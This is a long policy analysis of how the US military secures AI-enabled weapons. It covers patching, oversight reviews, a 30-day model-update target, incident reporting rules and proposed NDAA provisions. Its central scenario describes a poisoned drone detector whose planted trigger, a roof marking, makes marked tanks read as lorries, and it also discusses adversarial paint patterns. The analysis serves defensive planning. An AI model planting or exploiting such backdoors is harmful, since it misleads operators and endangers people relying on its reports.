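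The argument for accepting some of this risk is speed. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says failing to match enemies' use of AI would put the Army at a disadvantage. Earlier in 2026, 15 technology companies helped the Pentagon rehearse for an attack by thousands of autonomous agents at once, too many for human analysts to answer one by one. Pugh describes agents that would respond alongside a human operator for now and perhaps alone later. Quarantining one suspicious file is a reasonable place to start, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. The pilot should give the Army figures on false alarms before the Army hands larger decisions to agents.

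### Nuclear command

US rules on nuclear command concentrate on keeping people in control. Section 1638 of the 2025 NDAA makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that orders come from the command authorities and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no technical test for AI systems.

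The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further in one respect, committing the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover a model used to help decide whether a radar has detected missiles. But a posture review is an administration's policy, and a later administration can change it without congressional approval.

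A separate law requires Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and Cyber Command to assess the nuclear command system's cyber resilience every year. Congress passed the law in 2017, before language models became a practical concern. The assessment can still cover AI, since an attack on a model inside the system would affect the system's resilience.

Human control offers limited protection if the person deciding has been misled. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because exercise data had got into the live system. Officers checked the raw readings from satellites and radars, saw no missiles, and called off the alert. A model that merged those readings into one high-confidence assessment would make this check harder, unless officers could still see each sensor's readings.

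## Monitoring, patching and updating weapons in service

Nuclear forces and most other major weapons stay in service for decades, while attackers' methods change every year, so even a weapon that was secure on delivery needs software repairs for as long as it is used. The B-2 bomber had spent more than 16 years in operations and support, the phase after production, when the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Cybersecurity Requirements for Weapon Systems* (2021) reviewed it. The audit also covered Army aircraft's missile-warning equipment, which dates from a 1995 design.

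### Why patches reach weapons late

Two years after the Army receives the reconnaissance drone, a researcher might publish a flaw in the library that decodes its camera images. An administrator could patch an office laptop the same evening, but patching the drone would probably take much longer.

A weapon's computer may have too little memory for a new version of a software library, or may run an operating system that its maker no longer supports. The Army could replace a cheap drone, but a new computer in a bomber needs power, cooling and wiring, and must work with the rest of the aircraft.

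Many weapons rarely connect to a network, so technicians bring updates on a laptop or memory card. If they visit each unit every 90 days, a fix finished at a random time waits 45 days on average. Drones in storage may wait longer, and units end up with different software versions. The technicians' laptop is also a risk, because malware on it could spread to every weapon it connects to.

Isolating a weapon from outside networks only partly protects it. The Army's missile-warning equipment does not connect to any outside network, but it exchanges information with the aircraft that carries it. Anything with an antenna can also receive a hostile signal. Congress requires the Pentagon to report every year on cyberattacks that enter by radio and threaten the control computers inside weapons, vehicles and sensors.

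Safety certification can also delay patches. A faulty patch can crash an aircraft, so a change to software that shares a computer with the flight controls may require a new safety certification. Engineers often certify several patches together, which saves testing time but leaves known flaws open until the next release. Designers can reduce the delay by running the camera software and the flight controls on separate computers.

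The government may also lack the right to make the repair. If the drone's maker owns the source code and holds the only tools for building it, the Army has to wait for the maker and pay its price. The Department of War strategy of January 2026 requires open interfaces in AI purchases. These would let another company replace the whole camera module, including its model, but would not give the Army the right to alter the code inside. Older weapons would benefit little, because their contracts and designs predate the requirement.

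### The reviews Congress ordered

In 2014 an inspection of almost all the Pentagon's weapon programmes found "significant vulnerabilities", according to Defense One's *Congress Orders $200M Antivirus Scan for the Pentagon's Major Weapons* (2015). Section 1647 of the 2016 NDAA then required the Pentagon to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every major weapon system by the end of 2019, and allowed up to $200 million for the work. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided which weapons were most critical and should be evaluated first.

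The current text, in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, let the Secretary skip or postpone a weapon's evaluation by certifying that all its known vulnerabilities had minimal consequences. This exception is flawed because a weapon that nobody has examined closely has few known vulnerabilities. For any other weapon that would miss the deadline, the Secretary had to tell Congress the reason for the delay and when the evaluation would finish. The number of weapons that missed the deadline is unconfirmed.

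Two continuing duties may matter more than the original deadline. The Pentagon must set rules for reassessing each major weapon, and those rules must account for upgrades and new threats. A new AI model should count as an upgrade. The law sets no interval for these reassessments. Each military department must also name a senior official to ensure that assessments and repairs are planned and funded, because a programme manager can otherwise easily spend the money on longer range or a better camera.

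Congress had asked for some of this earlier. A 2011 law required the Pentagon to produce a software security strategy by that October, which had to cover updating old systems and fixing their critical flaws. The cheap drone would probably not get the section 1647 reviews, because they apply only to major weapon systems.

#### The Strategic Cybersecurity Program

A weapon can pass its own review and still fail because an enemy has attacked something it depends on, such as the software that plans its route or the pumps that fuel it. The Strategic Cybersecurity Program, which Congress established in 2017 and rewrote as permanent law in 2023, therefore examines whole missions. U.S. Code's *Strategic cybersecurity program* names four:

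- nuclear deterrence and strike
- selected long-range conventional strikes in the war plans for Europe and the Indo-Pacific
- offensive cyber operations
- missile defence of the United States

A programme office in the National Security Agency looks for weaknesses along each mission's "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. It ranks the repairs and helps to complete them. It also reviews the plans for a new system before the Pentagon approves full development, when changes are still fairly cheap. A separate office under the Secretary of Defense records whether the weaknesses have been fixed. This is a useful safeguard, because GAO found in 2018 that one programme had corrected only one of 20 known vulnerabilities.

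The programme has access to AI expertise because the Chief Digital and AI Officer is a member. If a model helps choose targets for long-range missiles in one of the selected war plans, the office should examine the model as part of the chain. The drone's reports to a brigade's artillery would normally fall outside all four missions.

The programme must report to the defence committees by 31 December each year on its staffing, its accomplishments and the section 1647 reviews. No public audit of the programme appears to exist, so outsiders cannot tell how many weaknesses it has found or how quickly the services fix them.

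### What auditors found

The inspector general's 2021 audit is the most favourable public evidence. Auditors examined five weapons in service and found that officials had met the Pentagon's security requirements for all five and updated protections as threats changed. They made no recommendations. Officials for one weapon had talked through possible attacks in a tabletop exercise to decide what penetration testers should try first.

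The audit also shows that a fielded weapon could go for years without being subject to the normal security rules. The missile-warning equipment did not have to follow a security framework until its managers moved it to the Risk Management Framework and obtained an authorisation to operate in 2019. By then, one of its two main parts had been in the support phase for 13 years. A military radio system entered the support phase in 2003 but did not begin moving to the framework until 2016. The B-2 received its authorisation in July 2020, during the audit, although it may have held an earlier one under different rules.

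DoD OIG did not choose the five weapons as a statistical sample. It examined whether officials had assessed threats and updated requirements, which is an easier standard to meet than keeping out a red team. Its result is therefore compatible with GAO's much worse findings from 2018, which came from test attacks on weapons still in development.

Audits of the networks around the weapons are less encouraging. Edwards (2022) reports in *DoD OIG Evaluates Pentagon Components’ Cyber Vulnerability Mitigation Measures in Follow-up Audit* that Pentagon organisations did not fix vulnerabilities consistently. In June 2026 the same inspector general, now called DoW OIG, reviewed 12 of its reports from the previous seven years and found that late patching and incomplete scanning kept recurring (DoW OIG, 2026). One of the 12 dealt with the Global Command and Control System, an older command system, and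 none of their titles mentions a particular weapon.

The reports made 41 recommendations on these problems, and the inspector general had confirmed that officials carried out 35. The same faults still kept appearing, so organisations were probably fixing the cases auditors found but not the habits that caused them. DoW OIG describes how backlogs build up when staff miss tests, put off approvals and install patches in some places but not others, all of which can easily happen with a drone fleet.

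Such delays now give attackers more opportunity. DoW OIG says they can target a newly known weakness within hours, where it once took weeks. It cites tests in which an AI model found more than 10,000 high and critical vulnerabilities and created working attacks on every major operating system and web browser. An enemy would still need a way to reach a weapon, but many weapons contain commercial software, and a 90-day maintenance cycle looks very slow when an attack can be prepared in hours.

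### Monitoring weapons in near real time

If a flaw will take months to patch, monitoring can show defenders whether anyone is exploiting it in the meantime. Section 228 of the 2026 NDAA requires a demonstration of near-real-time monitoring on weapon platforms, such as aircraft, ships or vehicles.

One way to monitor a weapon is to attach a device that reads the messages between its parts. On the drone, the device could raise an alarm if the camera's computer, which normally sends only vehicle reports, sent the autopilot a command to change course. Because the device only reads messages and doesn't change the certified software, it should be easier to approve than a patch. It still has to decode the messages, and many weapons use old data formats. A 2024 law required the Pentagon to draw up a five-year roadmap for adopting modern ones.

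Section 214 of the House Armed Services Committee subcommittee's draft for 2027 would expand the demonstration. The Pentagon would choose at least three more weapon platforms and send further reports to Congress on 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2029. It would also have to consider feeding the data into command, supply and maintenance systems, and to test building the monitoring into the platforms.

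The schedule could be tight. The draft would add the new requirement to the 2026 law with a deadline of two years after "this Act", which seems to mean 18 December 2027. The authority for the demonstration would expire in September 2028. If the Pentagon waited until the deadline to choose the extra platforms, it would have about nine months to fit the equipment, learn what normal traffic looks like and test whether the alarms work. According to Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 8800*, the committee has sent the bill to the full House, but it is unconfirmed whether section 214 survived.

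Connecting the data to maintenance systems makes sense, because a failing motor and an intruder can both produce strange messages, and mechanics can help tell them apart. But the connection also gives attackers another possible way into a weapon that may have had very few. A one-way link, which lets data out but nothing in, would remove most of that danger. The drone's radio link can carry only a little data, so its device might have to store the records until landing.

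Like zero trust, this kind of monitoring would miss a tank painted to fool the drone's model, because the drone's false report looks like any other message. To catch the mistake, someone has to keep a sample of the original images and check the model's answers against them.

### Stanton's warning and the turn to weapons

In a speech on 10 September 2026, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command and directs its main network agency, acknowledged that the military had "postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance" of its networks for three decades. He said it had done so even though it understands the readiness of a tank or a ship, and he told operators that they could no longer put off patches and operating system upgrades (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, 2026).

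Stanton was talking about networks, but his technical argument also applies to weapons. Defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, and he warned that AI can now chain several minor ones into a serious attack. On the drone's ground station, one flaw might reveal a drone's serial number. A second might let anyone who knows the number download a log, which might contain a password. A maintenance team that ranked the flaws separately could reasonably leave all of them for next year. Teams will always have to rank repairs, but they should check which flaws an attacker could combine.

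He also said that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which no fix exists when attackers start to use them, had grown tenfold. DefenseScoop gives no data to support the figure. Faster patching would not help against such flaws until a patch existed.

Automation is the obvious way to reduce a backlog, and Stanton wants more of it. But he would not accept an AI agent changing a network's settings if staff did not understand the change, because it might cut off a soldier's radio during a firefight. He suggested trying changes first on a digital twin, a software copy of the network. The Army could do something similar for its drones by patching one on a bench and flying it before patching the rest. This is hardest for the most valuable weapons, such as the B-2 bomber, because no spares are kept for testing.

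In November Stanton warned that the military could not move at the required speed without a standard architecture (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). Varied equipment adds to the work of patching, because a team that maintains nine types of ground station must test a patch nine times instead of once.

Funding rules may also need to be more flexible. The House subcommittee draft would let the Pentagon use any of its main categories of funding at every stage of a software product's life. At present, officials may have to decide whether a change counts as maintenance or new development before they can pay for it. That distinction makes little sense for a retrained model, because retraining repairs an old weakness and adds new behaviour at the same time.

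By December the Pentagon had turned its attention towards weapons and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as fuel pumps, ship engines and gun turrets. *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that defence leaders were working to secure old hardware as part of a department-wide effort.

Zero trust is harder to apply to weapons than to an office network, which is why the Pentagon has separate guidance for them. A turret controller from the 1990s cannot check a digital certificate. Engineers can put a newer device in front of it to check each command, but they must then decide what happens when a check fails. An email server can lock out a user whose certificate has expired, but locking a gunner out of a turret during an attack could get the crew killed. The turret therefore probably needs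 an emergency override, which must also be protected. The number of weapon programmes that have applied the guidance is unconfirmed.

### Replacing a model

A patch for the image-decoding library changes a few lines of code, so testers can work out which functions use those lines and focus on them. They cannot narrow their tests of a new model in this way, because its output for any image may have changed.

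An update can introduce new mistakes even when it improves overall accuracy. Suppose the drone's old model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test photographs right and the new one gets 9,600. The new model might have corrected 300 of the old model's 500 mistakes while making 200 new ones. If most of those 200 involve ambulances in snow, the new model is more dangerous to fly in winter, despite its better score. Testers need to compare the two models photograph by photograph, and separately for each kind of vehicle and condition.

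Operators add to the problem because they have learned the old model's typical errors. A soldier who knows that it confuses tanks with excavators will double-check excavators. After the update, the soldier may keep doing so while the new model confuses tanks with something else.

#### The 30-day target

Under the January 2026 strategy, the Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The Department of War also makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The requirement covers all levels of the military and does not allow more time for models that influence targeting.

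It applies most directly to commercial language models, such as the one that writes summaries for the brigade, but it could also affect the drone if the contractor rebuilt the vehicle detector on a newly released image model. The table lists what a careful team would then have to do. The durations are illustrative and assume a small team with its test site and equipment ready.

| Step | Work | Working days |
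|---|---|---|
| Further training | The contractor trains the released model on the Army's labelled photographs | 5 |
| File checks | Security staff record the model's origin, scan the file and note its hash | 1 |
| Recorded images | Testers compare the old and new models on photographs the contractor has never seen | 2 |
| Onboard computer | Engineers compress the model to fit the drone and repeat the comparison | 3 |
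| Red team | Attackers with the weights try painted patterns and decoys | 10 |
| Flights | Soldiers fly the drone over real vehicles in varied weather | 10 |
| Decision | Security staff update the evidence, and the authorising official reviews it | 5 |
| Installation | Technicians load the model and show operators what has changed | 5 |

The total is 41 working days, or a little over eight weeks, while the target of 30 calendar days allows about 21 working days. If the red team and the flights ran at the same time, the work would still take more than six weeks. To meet the target, the Army would have to drop both and finish everything else in exactly 21 working days, with no allowance for a failed test. An armed version would also fall under Directive 3000.09's rule on testing changes.

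More automation would save little time, because computers already do the quickest steps. The slower steps, such as waiting for snow, painting a tank and watching how a tired operator reacts, are much harder to speed up.

Frequent updates also make the test less reliable. Each time the contractor learns that a model failed on the hidden photographs, it learns something about them, even without seeing them. After a year of monthly attempts, a model could pass partly because the contractor has guessed well about what the test contains. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new photographs, which may take longer to collect and label than any single test takes to run.

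The Pentagon's 2024 test manual does not cover the language model, because it excludes generative AI. A team could run a few hundred old reports through the model, some with planted instructions, and compare the summaries. This could be done within 30 days, but it would reveal little about how the model handles injected instructions that the team had not thought to include.

#### The case for speed, and against it

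An outdated model is also a weakness. The enemy may have recovered a crashed drone, copied its model's weights and spent months developing a paint pattern that fools the model. The pattern remains useful for as long as that model stays in service. A detector may also never recognise a type of armoured vehicle that appeared after it was trained. The Department of War wants to send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which is a sound aim when the enemy is already exploiting the current model. If painted tanks are getting past half the drones, a replacement model with only three days of testing may well save lives, even though nobody has tested it in snow.

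However, the 30-day target does not depend on any such need. The 30 days start when a company releases a product, whether or not the enemy has changed how it paints its tanks. If the current model works well and no one has found a way to fool it, an extra month of testing does little harm.

Officials may be treating new AI models like ordinary software patches, which are urgent to install. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw is, so unpatched machines immediately become easier to attack. The release of a new model does not usually make the old one easier to fool. Waiting also has an advantage, because millions of civilian users will find some of the new model's faults in its first weeks. A military that installs every release within 30 days will discover more of those faults itself.

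Replacing the detector may also fail to remove the weakness, since the enemy's paint pattern may fool the new one too. The Army should test the new detector against that pattern before installing it, which would take an afternoon and could prevent a pointless update.

Teams can gain some speed by running an untested model in "shadow mode", where it analyses the same video as the old model but only the old model's reports go to the brigade. Analysts then review the cases where the two disagree, which are the most likely to reveal new mistakes. The drone's small computer may be unable to run both models at once, so the Army might have to save the video and run the new model on the ground. Shadow mode also tests the model only on what the drones happen to see, so it would give no warning of a pattern that the enemy was saving for a major attack.

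## Responding to incidents

If an enemy has a paint pattern that fools an AI system and saves it for a major attack, the first sign will be a run of wrong reports from that system during the battle. Someone has to notice the errors, report them, limit the harm and work out the cause. The Pentagon has no public procedure specifically for AI incidents, so its rules for cyber incidents apply.

Two documents contain most of the public rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyber Incident Handling Program* (2012) is a manual for incident handlers. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Incident Response* (2023) is an instruction that assigns duties and sets out the process for weapons and their embedded processors as well as office networks. The manual deals with routine response and leaves crises and active hostilities to further orders from Cyber Command, so a brigade at war might follow rules that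 are not public.

### An ordinary intrusion

The procedure suits conventional attacks reasonably well. Suppose a technician's memory card infects the reconnaissance drone's ground station with malware, and antivirus software raises an alarm. The brigade's cyber staff and their cybersecurity service provider check whether the alarm is real, then send a first report up the chain to the headquarters that is now Cyber Defense Command. The report must identify the affected systems, where on the network the activity took place, when someone first noticed it and how the attacker got in, and must estimate the time and resources needed for recovery. Responders add any indicators of compromise, which are traces that other units can search for, such as the hash of a malicious file.

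Staff next work out how serious the incident is. They choose one of nine labels for the attack's route, and "External/Removable Media" fits the memory card. They rate the loss of service from 1 to 7 and the location from 0 to 7. A location rating of 0 means that existing defences repelled the attack, and 6 includes aircraft flight controls. They also judge what information the attacker took or damaged, how predictable the recovery time is and who was responsible. These ratings help them set a severity level from 0 to 5. Levels 3 to 5 always count as major incidents, and an incident reaches level 3 if it is likely to demonstrably harm interests such as national security or public safety.

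Administrators weigh the possible damage against the brigade's need for the drone and the need to preserve evidence, and might then disconnect the laptop to contain the attack. They copy the disk for investigators before cleaning it. If they cannot trace the attacker, they can ask for forensic help from the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, which the Air Force runs. They then delete the malware, disable any stolen accounts, restore the laptop from a clean backup and install missing patches. Afterwards they record what they learned and figures such as the total time spent and the gap between the first and final estimates of the damage.

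The main time limits in the Department of Defense instruction are as follows.

| Report | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A unit reports the category and priority of a cyber incident | The chain up to Cyber Defense Command | As soon as possible, with later updates |
| A unit reports a suspected major incident | Cyber Command, which checks the rating | Immediately |
| A unit reports an apparent federal crime | Military criminal investigators or counterintelligence | Immediately |
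| A contractor reports an incident affecting protected defence information | The Cyber Crime Center or, for classified systems, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | 72 hours after discovery |
| Cyber Command reports a major incident | Designated committees of Congress | 7 days after the Pentagon has a reasonable basis to conclude that one occurred |
| Cyber Command sends a detailed account | The same committees | 30 days after the first notice |

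Major incidents that expose personal data follow separate rules. The 2012 manual also has its own appendix of reporting timelines. Each time limit in the table starts only when someone recognises a reportable incident, which is often the hardest part of handling an attack on a model.

### The contractor's 72 hours

Clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors and subcontractors to report incidents that affect covered defence information, which is roughly the controlled unclassified information that a company handles for a Pentagon contract. They must also report incidents that affect their ability to do work the Pentagon has designated as critical support for operations. A contractor that discovers an incident looks for evidence of compromise and files a report on a Pentagon website. The Cyber Crime Center assesses the report, immediately notifies the contracting officer, obtains any malware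 for analysis and helps other offices assess the damage.

This could protect the drone if its contractor noticed a strange login to the photograph server in March. The Army would know within three days and could have the labels checked before training finished. But if an employee at the labelling firm changed the labels from a valid account, there would be no strange login to discover and no malware to send. The contractor might not discover the change until the drone had been in service for a year, and the 72 hours would only begin then.

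The duty also depends on contracts, so the labelling firm must report only if its own contract contains the clause. The Army can fill some of the gap because the instruction requires Pentagon organisations to ensure that contracts clearly state a vendor's responsibilities for incident response. The Army could require the drone's maker to report unexplained changes to training labels or an unexplained drop in accuracy, even if no one had found an intruder. Section 1513 of the 2026 NDAA also requires a supplier framework that includes incident reporting, but the Pentagon has not published the framework.

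A three-day reporting deadline is short compared with the years it usually takes to develop a weapon, but an AI model can be updated overnight. A contractor that finds an intruder on the server it uses to send updates should phone the Army at once, since a poisoned model could be on every drone before the deadline.

### A poisoned model goes through the procedure

Suppose the labelling firm's employee, working for the enemy, has caused the drone's model to classify any tank with a certain marking on its roof as a lorry. The enemy now paints that marking on a few of its tanks.

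The procedure fails at the detection stage because the model file is the one the Army approved, so its hash matches and antivirus software finds nothing. The errors also look like ordinary mistakes. Suppose the model normally mistakes 2% of tanks for lorries and the brigade's analysts check video of 50 tanks a week, so they expect one mistake. If the enemy marks 4% of its tanks, the error rate rises to about 6%, or three mistakes in 50. But three or more mistakes would occur by chance in about 8% of ordinary weeks, so an officer could reasonably attribute them to the weather.

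If ten brigades pooled their figures, they would expect 10 mistakes and find about 30. If the errors were independent, chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a million weeks. The brigades would know that something had changed, but not what, because a snowstorm over all ten could have the same effect. The instruction does not tell brigades to pool such figures. Its definition of an incident, taken from a federal standard, is broad enough to cover a poisoned model, but a brigade has no reason to file a cyber report about a misidentified lorry until someone suspects an attack.

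If someone does, the first report is awkward to fill in. Staff can at first enter "Unknown" for the attack's route, but a later report should replace it. None of the nine labels covers training data, so staff would probably end up choosing "Other". The most useful indicator of compromise would be a photograph of the marking on the tank's roof, but the joint malware catalogue among the manual's tools is the wrong place to put it.

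The ratings could make the incident look minor. The scale for loss of service suits systems that stop or slow down, but this drone still flies and sends reports on time. The scale for information covers theft, destruction and accidental release. It has no category for information that an enemy has secretly altered and the brigade is still using, even though the table's heading includes the word "corrupted". Severity depends on the harm to national security, so staff can still set a high level if they connect the false lorries with a lost position, but they may not make that connection in the first few days.

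Disconnecting the ground station would contain the problem, but it would stop the true reports as well as the false ones. A better temporary measure would be to have an analyst check by eye every object reported as a lorry, though this would take staff from other work. The Army must also find out who else uses the model. The assessment records that let several systems share one model should help with this, if they have been kept up to date.

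Investigators may also lack evidence. Organisations must give them the digital logs associated with an incident and verify the logs' integrity, but the instruction does not specifically require a system to record the images its model processed. The drone may have sent only the words "lorry, 91% confidence" and recorded over the video after landing. If the image survives, investigators can remove the marking with editing software and run the model again. A change from "lorry" to "tank" would be strong evidence that the marking caused the error, but it would not prove that anyone planted the weakness, because a model that nobody has tampered with can also have unexpected weaknesses. To prove tampering, investigators would need the contractor's photographs and a record of who had labelled them.

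Recovery may fail without anyone noticing. The instruction lists restoring systems from clean backups, rebuilding them from scratch and replacing compromised files with clean versions. The backup of the drone's model is an exact copy of the poisoned one, and a contractor who rebuilt the model from the same photographs would poison it again. The Army needs a model trained without the false labels, which could take many weeks to make. Responders must then confirm that the system works normally, but the poisoned model would pass this check because it works normally on every tank without the marking. The manual has a section on recovering without technical analysis, which makes sense for a laptop that soldiers need back in an hour. A brigade that did this with the drone would reload the poisoned model and keep using it.

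The lessons may not reach everyone who needs them either. Most of the specific follow-up measures in the instruction concern security policy, software settings and malware detection. They could help an administrator configure the next ground station, but whoever hires the next labelling firm might never hear about the case.

The rules do not forbid treating a strange model error as an attack, so a determined investigator could still complete all these steps. But the rules give little help to an officer who has a vague suspicion and no malicious file.

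### The proposed AI incident programme

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 subcommittee text for the 2027 NDAA would create a central programme to report, track, analyse and fix problems with the Pentagon's AI. The law firm Wiley calls the programme the first of its kind but says many details remain vague (*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, 2026).

The programme would start from what a system did. An AI incident would be an event in which an AI system:

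- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades performance or reliability, in real use or in a realistic test
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

The last item covers near misses. If an analyst noticed the gun barrel on a "lorry" and stopped the false report, the brigade would still report the incident. The programme would also collect reports of vulnerabilities, meaning exploitable weaknesses and systemic problems that could materially affect a mission, even if no enemy had used them.

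The Secretary of Defense would choose an official to receive the reports, look for trends and issue alerts. The official would also decide whether each case needed a department-wide, programme-level or local response. The table shows how this would change the drone's case.

| Step | Problem under the cyber rules | Likely effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | One brigade's errors look like bad luck | Brigades could report a loss of reliability without suspecting an attack, and the official could combine their reports |
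| First report | No label fits the attack | Reporters could describe the model's behaviour, and the official would standardise the reports |
| Categorisation | The scales suit outages, theft and destruction | The official would ask how widely the Pentagon needed to respond |
| Containment | Other units may use the same model | The official could coordinate restrictions across all of them |
| Evidence | The drone may have saved no images | Investigators would get faster access to existing records |
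| Recovery | The backup is poisoned too | In department-wide cases, someone would have to confirm that the remedy was in place |
| Lessons | Buyers of training data may not hear of the case | The official could issue alerts, and yearly reports to Congress would cover trends and any advice on testing and buying AI |

The programme would help most at the start of a response, because a brigade could report that its model was failing without first working out why. It would also cover development, so testers could report odd results before a drone reached a brigade.

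The text is less helpful on evidence because it calls for a way to share relevant logs, system data and information about models, but would not require anyone to keep them. Requiring drones to save the image behind every report, or at least a random sample of these images, would help investigators more than quick access to records that may not have been kept. The text also requires "prompt" reporting without defining the term, so one unit could report within an hour and another within a month.

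#### Protection for people who report

Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could make protected reports. An employee at the labelling firm who saw a colleague relabelling tanks could therefore report it directly to the Pentagon, perhaps before training began. The existing cyber rules, by contrast, require the organisation handling an incident to notify the insider-threat programme if an authorised user caused it. This is sensible for catching spies, but it may discourage a soldier who has loaded the wrong file from admitting it.

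The Pentagon could not punish someone "on the basis of that report alone", but it could still discipline the soldier for the mistake the report revealed. The text restricts only the Pentagon, so if the labelling firm dismissed its employee for speaking up, the employee would have to seek protection under another law.

#### Proof before continued use

In department-wide cases, the official would have to require a written plan for correcting the problem, and confirmation that the plan's measures were in place before operational use continued. This is the programme's strictest rule, and it directly addresses the danger of reloading a poisoned model, but it might not apply to the drone. If only the Army used the model, the official would probably classify the case as programme-level, and the text leaves the choice of remedy open in those cases. Even in department-wide cases, the text requires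 confirmation of mitigation measures only "if any" exist, so a plan without them would need no confirmation.

The rule could also hurt troops. The section contains no exception for urgent military need, so a department-wide finding could ground a reconnaissance fleet during an attack. An enemy might mark a few tanks conspicuously to bring this about. The danger is limited because the remedy need not be a new model. Ordering analysts to check every lorry by eye could count as mitigation, and a unit could start that the same day. However, officials who feared grounding a fleet would have a reason to classify cases too low. A narrow exception, with notice to Congress each time someone used it, would be better than misclassified cases.

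### Where the bill stands

The full House committee kept the incident programme when it approved the bill. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, every Republican and several Democrats voted in favour, and 12 Democrats voted against. The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that combines the House bill with the committee's own version, which it had approved in June.

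The negotiated bill is the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the bill keeps the AI incident programme, or in what form and under what section number. Its section 219 has the same title as the subcommittee's proposal on monitoring weapons, which was section 214 in May. Section 234 provides for a pilot programme on automated data security tools for AI systems. Such tools typically find where an organisation keeps sensitive data and check who can access it, which could help the Army discover that too many people were able to edit its training photographs.

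The bill was still a draft on 9 December, according to Myers (2026) in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*. The existing cyber procedure therefore still applies.

### Who answers for network defence

Responding to a poisoned drone model would involve many offices. The 2023 instruction assigns duties to ten named officials and to the head of every Pentagon organisation. The Chief Information Officer's staff write the policy, while Cyber Command confirms major incidents and reports them to Congress. The two jointly decide when a major incident is over. The National Security Agency handles warnings and threat analysis, the Air Force runs the Cyber Crime Center, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering coordinates damage assessments. Responsibilities also change. In 2023, for example, the assistant secretary for space policy was the Secretary's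 principal cyber adviser.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports rising tension between the Chief Information Officer and the assistant secretary for cyber policy over who is ultimately responsible for digital operations, especially offensive ones. The House and the Senate committee proposed different remedies.

Section 1502 of the House subcommittee text would order the Pentagon to review its cyber roles and name one official accountable for the security of its information networks. The Pentagon would brief Congress on its first findings within 45 days of enactment, report the results within 90 days and make all the changes within a year. It could merge functions and reassign staff, but would have to give Congress 15 days' notice before moving or ending a function. It could create a new office only if it judged one necessary, and could not change duties that a law expressly assigns.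 The Record reports that the bill the House passed still called for a "review and realignment".

The Senate's draft would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would be both Chief Information Officer and principal cyber adviser. The change would take effect in two years. It is unconfirmed whether the negotiated bill contains either proposal.

The House approach requires a report to Congress that maps who currently does what and which duties come from statute. But 90 days is a short time to produce an honest account of so many offices, each of which will be defending its staff and budget. The Senate's merger would settle part of the dispute by law, although Cyber Command would still need to work with the new under secretary during an attack. Either approach could leave an official formally accountable for networks that other people control. If that official cannot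 make the Army fund a repair or disconnect a dangerous system, naming them will mainly make it easier to assign blame after an incident.

The review might also leave open who must act when a model on a drone goes wrong, even if it settles who defends the Army's servers. It concerns "information networks", and its list of offices to examine does not include the Chief Digital and AI Office or the operational test office, though the Secretary could add both.

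### One reporting channel or two

Section 1501 would add a programme and a responsible official for AI incidents, which is in tension with Section 1502's aim of reducing duplication among the offices that handle cyber incidents.

There is a good case for a separate AI reporting channel because most model failures are not attacks. A detector that fails in snow needs an engineer and more training images taken in snow, and cyber analysts who received hundreds of such reports would soon stop reading them carefully. AI specialists would be more likely to recognise that similar mistakes in three brigades had a common cause. People may also report their own errors more readily to an office that looks for lessons than to one that works closely with criminal investigators.

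Separate channels for reporting cyberattacks and AI failures would require the brigade to guess which to use, because nobody knows at the start whether a failure is an accident or an attack. Many attacks on models also begin with an ordinary intrusion. If someone stole a password, logged in to the ground station and replaced the model file, the cyber team might find the login while the AI team found the strange reports. Neither would understand the attack until they shared their findings. The brigade would also have to fill in two forms, meet two sets of deadlines and answer two requests for the same logs while it is fighting.

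The Pentagon could improve the existing channel without a new law by adding labels for data poisoning, evasion and prompt injection, a category for altered information, and questions about the model's version and whether anyone has saved its inputs. These changes would be inexpensive and would help with attacks that someone already suspects. They would help less with the slow rise in errors that each brigade attributes to the weather, because the channel would still have no obvious place for reports of poor performance.

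The best arrangement is probably a single reporting point that serves two teams. If a drone misidentified a tank as a lorry, a soldier would report it there, and both teams would see the report and share the evidence. Protections for people who report should apply to any report made there, since a soldier cannot know which team will handle the case. The House text would allow this arrangement because it does not specify which organisation the responsible official must belong to. If the Secretary chose someone outside the cyber organisations, that official and those organisations would need a written agreement on sharing reports, including a time limit in hours.

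## British, NATO, Chinese and international rules

Since 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence has made the official in charge of delivering a weapon responsible for its security too, though no British official does quite the same job as the Pentagon's authorising official. In 2024 the ministry added a directive on AI. NATO, China, India and the United Nations have published much less, and few of their texts are binding. The European Union's binding security laws for AI and software exempt military products.

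### Britain's Secure by Design policy

The Ministry of Defence's *Rule 10*, since withdrawn, required British military computer systems to have formal security approval, called accreditation, before they could hold official information. UKAuthority's *MoD adopts secure by design for cyber security* reported that the ministry planned to stop accrediting systems at the end of a programme and instead hold their owners and delivery teams accountable. A weak design is expensive to change by the end of a programme, and the people involved want the reviewer to approve it.

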